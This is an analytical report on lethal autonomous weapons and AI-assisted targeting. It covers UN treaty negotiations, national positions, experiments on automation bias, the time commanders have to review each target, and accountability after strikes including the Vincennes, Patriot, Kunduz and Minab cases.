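Turkey accepted the report only on certain understandings, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. It said that "must" in the text only restates duties each state already has, and that human judgement and control do not mean constant direct control of a weapon. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. A government's support for the report on conditions like these is weak evidence that it would accept the same words as law.

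The group's most useful result may be its definition of the weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the adopted report, which defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

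The chair explained that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on its capability, whatever its designers intended, so a drone with an unused autonomous mode would count. He also said, much as the American directive does, that a weapon is autonomous if it chooses its targets from a class, but not merely because it attacks a particular formation that people have picked.

The components need only be "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk! points out that a modern network may take data from one sensor, analyse it elsewhere and pass the result to whichever weapon is nearest, so the combination can change from strike to strike. Read literally, the definition might include a sensor or analysis program merely because it could feed data to an autonomous weapon.

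The human approvals before the minibus strike would normally keep it outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. But if the same software and munition could have attacked without those approvals, a lawyer could argue that the combination was still an autonomous weapon. The definition doesn't rule out this argument, and governments that want to keep targeting software out of any treaty will probably try to have it excluded.

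SIPRI (2025) recommended that states consider whether targeting decision-support systems need a separate international process, while recognising that each approach has drawbacks. Separate talks could focus on how people use the systems' recommendations, but they could also take another decade, during which most AI-assisted strikes would have no specific international rules.

### What the Review Conference decided

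The group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. By early September, more than 70 states had accepted the draft elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the adopted text a sufficient starting point, although it did not reflect all the progress made. Austria warned that another mandate limited to discussion would not settle the outstanding issues.

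Russia delayed the opening of the UN arms conference by disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such a protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons. Under the consensus rule, their opposition blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

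On 21 November the states agreed instead that the expert group would "elaborate an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, defended this as a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gave a less positive assessment, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

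Thöni has a point, since the old mandate was only for elements and the new one is for an instrument. But postponing the decision on its legal form lets a government that opposes a treaty spend two years bargaining for a weaker text in return for its consent, and then still refuse to make it binding.

### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that restricts the weapons as well as their users' conduct. In its August paper, it supports the draft elements as a starting point but proposes two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that attack people, including any triggered by a person's presence or contact. The other would restrict the rest to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

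The December draft had limited use to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. The ICRC objects that the restriction on targets was later dropped, and illustrates its importance with a civilian bus. If an army borrows the bus to carry soldiers, the bus is a lawful target until it returns to ordinary service. A drone could still recognize the bus correctly after that and kill its civilian passengers.

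The restriction would not protect the bus in the valley, because the drone was looking for rocket launchers, which are military by nature, and mistook the bus for one. The ICRC's broader 2021 position deals better with that kind of error, because it would also limit where, for how long and on what scale forces use these weapons, and would allow them only where no civilians are present.

The ICRC relies on existing duties to determine who is responsible, and tries to ensure that users can foresee enough to carry out those duties. It wants to keep the traceability clause on records, but its paper does not propose a strike log.

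### Declarations and resolutions

Governments have agreed much more easily on principles that create no legal duties. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, among them that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" and that weapons should operate within a responsible human chain of command. None of the principles mentions records. The rolling text repeats the two on accountability and chain of command almost word for word, so the later talks added little on responsibility.

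The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it would apply to the software that mislabelled the minibus. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, personnel should use "appropriate care", and the state's own defence staff should be able to audit data sources and design documents. Like the Pentagon's AI principles, it does not call for a log of each strike.

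REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, began in The Hague in 2023. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending signed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. Britain, France and Germany signed, but the United States and China declined. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays one analyst's view that China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use", while the United States wanted to keep its freedom of action and make rules among its allies. The analyst is plainly unsympathetic to Washington and is guessing at motives. The refusals are still significant because signing would have created no legal obligation.

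The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so it can record opinions that the Geneva talks cannot turn into decisions. Resolution 80/57 of 2025 addresses the human role and accountability, and calls on the convention's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In committee, 156 states voted for it (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The resolution is not binding and does not assign responsibility for a strike to anyone.

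Separate resolutions on military AI in general have led to a new UN forum, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) examines. The forum may suit targeting software better than talks confined to weapons, but governments can also use it to put off decisions in those talks.

| Text | Does it bind states? | Whom it makes responsible | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rolling text, December 2025 | No | States and individuals, within a chain of command | Investigations of possible violations, but no strike log |
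| ICRC proposals | Only if states put them in a treaty | Users of the weapon, under existing law | Traceability |
| 2019 guiding principles | No | People, within a chain of command | None |
| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Senior officials and relevant personnel | Design documents that defence staff can audit |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | No | People, within clear chains of command | No strike log |
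| Resolution 80/57 | No | Nobody in particular | None |

*Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) finds that the Geneva expert group's report places few direct obligations on the firms that develop autonomous capabilities. The paper calls for continuing legal review whenever somebody materially modifies a system. Such a review might have caught the engineer's decision to lower the software's threshold two days before the minibus strike, but only if it covered targeting software and treated a changed setting as a material modification.

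### What individual governments have written

Britain has gone further than most states in assigning responsibility for military AI to specific people. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, requires defence organisations to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer oversees the organisation's compliance with the ministry's ethical principles when it develops and uses AI.

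The British officer answers for how an organisation manages AI in general, whereas the designated commander in the HALO Act would answer for engagements. After the minibus strike, investigators could ask the British officer who had assessed the lower threshold and whether anyone had told the units using the software. The American bills don't make a named person responsible for those matters. But the British directive does not make the officer answerable for the battalion commander's decision, so a country would need both roles to cover the whole strike.

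British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government has said this can mean real-time supervision or limits set beforehand. A British commander could therefore send a drone over the valley for two hours if the limits were suitable. The ministry wrote these rules for itself and can change them without a vote in Parliament.

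NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One calls for "clear human responsibility" to ensure accountability. Another asks for AI that is understandable and transparent, with review procedures at alliance or national level. The principles are political commitments and do not specify who is responsible when several allies take part in one strike. If one ally's software finds a vehicle, another's analyst confirms it and a third's aircraft attacks, each government can say that clear human responsibility existed but lay with another ally's officer.

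**China** supports some new rules but defines the forbidden weapons narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks called weapons unacceptable if they were lethal, acted without human control throughout a mission, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and could learn to exceed human expectations. The paper seems to require all five features. If so, a weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban, even if its operator lacked the information to decide when to use the switch. In September China welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate, without committing to a treaty.

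**Russia** sees no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate said in the same debate that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm, and that human control was important but each state should decide what form it takes. Under that approach, Russia could call almost any arrangement human control, and other states would have no agreed standard for disputing it.

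**Israel** has also argued in the Geneva talks that existing law is sufficient. It says people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life, including in design, testing, approval and the decision to use it. This is a fair description of how weapons come into service, but it makes any one person's responsibility harder to identify.

**Austria** wants a binding protocol that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. It argued in September that humans must always remain in control and that a patchwork of national interpretations would undermine the law. Austria accepted the consensus text as a foundation, although the text fell well short of what it wanted, with important paragraphs deleted late in the talks. Austria cares so much about a treaty because its position requires other states to accept limits they would not choose for themselves.

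### Is a chain of command enough?

Nearly all these governments accept that people must remain responsible and that the law of armed conflict applies. They also agree on some of the limits. The December draft lists target types, duration, area and number of engagements among the things states should restrict. They disagree about who sets those limits. Russia and the United States want each state, and in practice each commander, to set them case by case. Austria and the ICRC want some of them fixed in advance for everyone.

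The law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit, which is the first argument for leaving regulation to states. Human Rights Watch wants stronger rules, but its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) acknowledges that much of the draft's list of prohibitions largely repeats existing law. An opponent of a treaty can argue that those parts are unnecessary and that the new parts might do harm.

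Suppose fighters launch rockets from a pickup truck and jam all the radio links around it. The truck is a lawful target because of how they use it, but it is not a military objective by nature, so the ICRC's rule would forbid an autonomous drone from attacking it. The commander could still lawfully shell the area. If shelling hits civilians in one attack out of 50 and the drone would do so in one out of 500, shelling is ten times as likely to hit civilians. A responsible commander who knew both figures would choose the drone, and it is hard to argue that a rule forbidding that choice protects civilians in this case.

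A treaty also binds only the states that join it, and its members would struggle to check on one another. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval to fire and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. An army that kept to the limits could end up fighting one that had secretly dropped them.

Advocates of binding limits argue that a named officer may have had no real control over what happened. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) maintains that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. The responsibility gap supports this argument, because a chain of command could have a named person at every level and still contain nobody whom a court could fairly convict over the bus.

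Limits on area and time reduce the danger regardless of who gives the order, even if the drone itself is no better. Suppose the drone over the valley mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it sees for a rocket launcher. If 300 civilian vehicles use the road during its two hours, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is about 26 per cent. If the commander confines it to a side valley for half an hour, and only ten vehicles pass, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A cap of one engagement would also stop it from repeating the mistake.

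Existing law may already require commanders to set such limits, but an officer under pressure to destroy launchers can persuade himself that two hours is reasonable. Fixed limits would make individual responsibility easier to enforce. If a rule forbade such drones wherever civilian traffic was present, for example, investigators could compare the officer's order with the rule.

The pickup truck example is the best objection to the ICRC's rule on targets, but it is a weak objection to a ban on weapons that attack people, because people can surrender after the launch. It also does not show that states should have no binding limits on area and duration. A treaty could allow attacks on vehicles in clear military use under tighter conditions than attacks on tanks, though each such exception would give a determined government more room to argue about what the treaty permits.

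The convention's members have agreed to a ban by consensus before. In 1995 they adopted a protocol prohibiting lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it later. Those lasers were easier to give up than autonomous drones, which armies are already using and which Russia openly regards as an advantage.

Supporters of a treaty could instead turn to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, though Russia's delegate said in September that discussing the weapons in another forum would be counterproductive. A majority in the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted the same way could bind dozens of armies that have few of these weapons and leave out the ones that use them most.

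## Can the named commander exercise real judgment over each strike?

Laws that hold a person responsible for an AI-assisted strike assume that the person can judge it. That assumption fails if the person has only seconds per target or almost never disagrees with the software. The evidence comes from the pace of recent campaigns, officers' accounts, and experiments in which a machine gives people bad advice.

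### How long is there for each target?

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American campaign and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 342 a day. There is no public count of the officers who approved them. One possible figure is 20, the size of the targeting cell in the Army's exercises with Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target.

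The table assumes that each officer spends an entire 12-hour shift reviewing targets and that each target needs only one reviewer. For the hourly goal, it assumes that every officer works the full hour.

| Pace | One officer reviews every target | 20 officers share the targets |
|---|---|---|
| First day in Iran: 1,000 targets | 43 seconds each | 14 minutes each |
| Average over 38 days: 342 a day | 2 minutes each | 42 minutes each |
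| Army goal: 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds each | 72 seconds each |

The second column is probably too generous. A cell of 20 includes analysts and planners, and if only four of them can approve a strike, they have under three minutes per target on the first day. Rejected targets also take time, so if officers turn down half of what they see, the time for each decision halves again.

However, an officer who studied a target's file before the war may need only a minute to check what has changed, provided the file is up to date.

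Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, work that 14 officers could finish in a day. The pace in Iran therefore does not prove that nobody exercised judgement, but it was too fast for the HALO Act's single four-star officer to judge each strike.

If the Army's cell of 20 handled as many targets as the 2003 cell of more than 2,000, staff time per target fell by about 99 per cent. Staff had spent much of that time copying data between systems, but some of it gave them a chance to notice mistakes.

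### The 20 seconds of Lavender

The best-known claim about review time concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The officers said a check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

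If that error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking a target's sex would catch hardly any errors of the kind Abraham described, such as listing a man who shared a militant's name.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

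Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, from December 2024, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the claim that officers spent only seconds on each name "likely incorrect" in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Their conclusion appears in a footnote to a paper on another subject, so it does not settle the matter. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since one officer may have spent 20 seconds on a name that others had examined for longer.

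The *New York Times* reported that same month that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. If the important choices were the confidence level and the civilian limit, an officer who spent 20 minutes reviewing a name would still have been applying other people's decisions, and a law that named only that officer would leave out the people who made them.

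### Maven in the war with Iran

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven in Iran. Brennan describes Claude as a "reasoning layer" on top of Maven's other functions. An officer could therefore receive a detected target from one model and an argument for striking it from another. If the two outputs agree, the officer may mistake them for independent sources even when both rest on the same drone video.

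Former officials told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale" with military victory. If so, commanders have used the time AI saves to strike more targets instead of examining each one.

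Feldstein was also one of five witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, held after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had drawn attention to AI targeting. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among its concerns. Oliverio reported the witnesses' doubts about human approval. The witnesses included staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch but no serving commander. They were better placed to describe the danger than to establish how long anyone had looked at a target in Iran.

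The Pentagon could use its own records to determine whether commanders can exercise real judgment over each strike. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. It would be especially useful to know how many officers approved strikes and what share of the software's recommendations they refused. If they refused almost none, either the recommendations were excellent or the officers weren't really reviewing them, and checking a random sample of strikes could show which.

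The time for judgement may shrink further. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that would produce target options faster than a commander can read them.

### What experiments show about bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook something because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

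Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation, which might be wrong, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. The study covered the general public, so it could not show where trained officers fall on that curve.

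Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent.

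Those figures overstate both groups' resistance to bad advice, because the AI was wrong in only about half of the trials. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

The researchers suggest that military education may help, but say they cannot prove it. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time, while the public group was right only 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to ignore advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

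The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the figure seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. If every cadet were included, 236 cadets completing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of those rounds, would produce about 520 trials, and the paper counts 516.

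Colin Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) is much less reassuring. In its two experiments, more than 500 people in total controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent.

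The two studies probably differ in large part because West Point's cadets could check a visible tail against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An officer with clear video and other intelligence is closer to the cadets, while one who sees a blurred shape for a few seconds is, regardless of rank, closer to Holbrook's participants.

If 50 of 1,000 recommendations in a day were wrong, officers who accepted bad advice as often as the cadets did would approve about four of the 50. Officers who accepted it 60 per cent of the time would approve 30. Neither rate comes from real targeting, so the example only illustrates how much the conditions of review can affect the number of wrong recommendations approved.

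In the West Point test, the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In real review, a Maven user usually sees the yellow box first, and it is harder to form an independent opinion of a vehicle that software has already marked. The test also could not measure what people overlook when the software marks nothing. The cadets were not tired, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

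Other work with military participants mostly measures attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys in which participants trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how forces should use and oversee it. Their caution is a good sign, although officers may behave differently in combat. In 2003, trained American crews shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet with Patriot missiles after the system mistook the aircraft for incoming missiles.

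More accurate software may make people check less. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An officer who has seen 499 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### Judgement before the launch

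A commander who launches an autonomous weapon into an area exercises judgement over the place, the time and the type of target, but not over each strike.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz recounts that in 2024 a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets and that those who launch the swarm know "everything will be dead" inside the area they have chosen.

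That statement is defensible only if everything in the area is a lawful target. A commander might know this about a stretch of front line that civilians left long ago and that other drones have watched all morning. Even there, a soldier may be wounded or surrender after the launch, so a judgement made before launch is much more reliable when the target is an empty vehicle or a radar.

The commander's knowledge of the area also goes out of date. Suppose a civilian enters the area once every ten hours on average. The chance that one arrives within ten minutes of the commander's last look is under 2 per cent, but within two hours it is about 18 per cent. This chance grows from the last look rather than from launch, so a long flight to the area makes the commander's knowledge less reliable before the weapon begins to search.

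A Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 shows a different failure. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and had no link to it in flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people. If the operators chose those particular tanks, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous in American terms. Choosing the right target would not have protected the people near the building, because the drone never reached the tanks. The operators also had to judge the route and what would happen if the drone came down early.

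Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that human control is an illusion when jamming cuts off the drone, since nobody can verify what it detected. That seems too strong for a ten-minute attack on warships in open water, where the commander has already settled nearly everything that matters. But it is fair for a long search through a town, where what the commander knew at launch is a poor guide to what the drone will find. In that case, a person should either review each target or keep the weapon out of the town.

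### Can AI improve a commander's judgement?

People made deadly targeting mistakes before they had AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software could plausibly have spotted the outdated address in the first case and warned the crew in the second that the building was on the no-strike list. Kahn and colleagues add the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

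The clearest gain in Iran was in defence. Brennan reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot can make a better decision with a current warning than with one that is half an hour old.

The evidence on attacks is mostly about speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI could shorten the 72-hour cycle in which American forces plan air missions, while maintaining quality and human judgement. Their cases are proposals, so they have no error rates to report. During those 72 hours, someone can also learn that a different group now controls a building. A shorter cycle would let planners use newer information but give them fewer chances to reconsider a strike.

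Evidence from Maven's early use is discouraging but far from conclusive. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) finds that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the software arrived in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced harm. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year, so the rise may have had little to do with the software.

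Shabibi describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. Detecting the vehicle did not establish who was in it, which the commander needed to know. Better detection gives a commander more such judgments to make, and it helps only if there is time to make them.

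The Modern War Institute at West Point sensibly wants AI to support people, not replace them, when they check the rules of engagement, proportionality and military necessity. Officers would then leave searching to the machine and spend their time on these judgments, which a detector cannot make.

### Remedies for weak review

A second source helps most when the reviewer has not already seen the first. Beyer's bill would require a second source but does not say which one reviewers should check first. Analysts could watch the clip and record what they see before the software reveals its label, much as the cadets did. They would still know that the software had flagged something, so a unit would need to mix in clips that the software had not flagged. Independent review of 342 targets a day, at five minutes each, would take 28.5 hours, which three officers could share.

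A minimum review time for each strike would follow from Human Rights Watch's demand that the speed and scale of operations stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". A commander under pressure to approve strikes faster could cite the rule, though it could not ensure that an officer used the time to think. Troops under fire would need an exception, which Congress would have to define narrowly because almost any target in a war can look urgent.

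**A cap on targets** follows from the minimum review time. With ten minutes per review and 12-hour shifts, 20 approving officers could review 1,440 targets a day, more than the United States struck on the first day in Iran. Four officers could review only 288, fewer than the campaign's daily average. A cap tied to staffing would therefore not have to slow a campaign, but the military would have to add reviewers if it wanted more strikes. That requirement is much easier to defend than a fixed number of targets.

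Some evidence supports **training**. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Considering how much an adviser has been tested helps only if the description is true, and in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often. Probasco reports that soldiers using Maven in exercises noticed its performance drop as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Officers who know that glare impairs a detector have a reason to doubt it on a bright afternoon. On-screen explanations are less dependable because simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite.

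Testing whether operators reject bad advice is probably the most valuable remedy, because it measures whether they do so, while the other remedies only try to encourage it. A unit could insert false recommendations into an exercise and count how many its officers approve. Airport security services already do something similar when they project fake images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Kelly's bill would test a different skill, how well operators identify targets by hand.

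The test needs enough false targets to be reliable. An officer who approves 10 per cent of bad recommendations has about a 4 per cent chance of rejecting all 30 in a test, and a much higher chance of rejecting all five in a shorter one. The test also needs correct recommendations, or officers will learn to pass by rejecting everything. It should run at the pace of a real campaign, because an officer who catches every false target when given ten minutes for each may miss half of them when given 43 seconds. The Pentagon should know that before it names the officer as responsible for the strikes.

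## Who has been held responsible when such strikes went wrong?

Bills such as the HALO Act are based on the assumption that a named commander and a detailed record make it easier to hold someone responsible. Past American targeting errors provide a partial test of this assumption, because in some of them investigators already knew who gave the order and had good data on what happened.

### The captain of the Vincennes

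On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane, and the crew told Captain Will Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. Rogers fired two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

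Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. The data Aegis had recorded contradicted the crew, showing that the plane had been climbing and sending a civilian identification code. An operator had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft near the airfield. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that crew members under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. But he also recommended showing altitude on the ship's large screens, which suggests that the design had made the error easier. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after he learned of a possible threat.

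Nobody was punished. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci dropped the one sanction a superior had proposed, a letter of censure for an officer who coordinated the ship's air defence. The Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his time in command.

The HALO Act's designated commander would have added little here, since everyone knew who had fired. A fuller record might have helped explain the error. Later analysts suggested that Aegis had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a distant American jet that really was descending. If so, anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. A record of each person's screen and questions could have tested that theory.

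### The Patriot batteries

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

A British board of inquiry found faults on both sides. The Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had followed their training, which had not prepared them well for false alarms.

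Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently to prepare them for a possible shot, but the system was in automatic mode and it fired. By Scharre's account, the officer's order led directly to the launch, although the officer had not decided to launch.

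The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that operators had learned to trust software that ran largely automatically. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. With so many encounters, even a very unlikely failure could kill a friendly crew. The board wanted operators to have more control.

No penalty for any soldier became public. The battery's commander had acted much as the army had taught, so it would have been more useful to name whoever had accepted the classification criteria, probably years before the war. Neither the HALO Act nor Beyer's House bill requires the Pentagon to identify that person, although a complete record of the settings and their approval could show who it was.

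### Sixteen people and a hospital

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew fired for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Software did not choose the target. The crew had been looking for a building a few hundred metres away that Afghan forces said the Taliban held.

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, appointed three generals from outside his command to investigate, and later approved their report. They found that the gunship's crew had taken off early without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. A data link then failed, so headquarters couldn't send them the list. After evading a suspected missile, the gunship was so far from its planned position that its sensors pointed at an open field when the crew entered the target's coordinates.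 The crew chose the nearest large building that seemed to match the description. The American commander on the ground, who could not see the building, authorised the attack.

The crew's headquarters at Bagram could also have stopped the attack. A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates there. Staff at the headquarters had the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but did not notice the match.

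The military took administrative action against 16 people, including a general. The measures included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining, but nobody faced a court-martial. In April 2016 Central Command published a report of more than 3,000 pages, with the names of those disciplined blacked out.

The investigators knew who had authorised the strike and had the gunship's recordings, so a designated commander and a target selection record would have changed little. But no prosecutor had a criminal charge that fitted a mistake. Votel, who by then led Central Command, said that the term "war crime" was usually reserved for intentional acts. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch disagreed, pointing to earlier prosecutions for recklessness (discussed in Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?*, 2016). Cox (2020), a retired army lawyer, argues that recklessness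 should not be enough.

Kunduz is still the strongest example of discipline among these cases, perhaps because people made every decision. Investigators could trace each failure to someone who had skipped a step, and nobody could argue that a machine had worked as designed.

### What went wrong in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Teachers had been calling parents and asking them to collect their children because bombs were falling on Tehran. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

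The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and its building was part of that base until it was fenced off more than a decade ago. Just Security notes that the Guard's buildings on the block were a lawful target, so the legal dispute is mainly about the school.

Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the error. An official told the Associated Press that an analyst had apparently recognised the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets never learned of it.

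Nobody has published evidence that AI misidentified the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the site probably came from a target list American forces had built over decades. Military lawyers check that list, and people would have reviewed the target again in the day or two before the attack.

A later account gives AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation into an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence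 its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that looks for such inconsistencies. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline overstates what the officials said.

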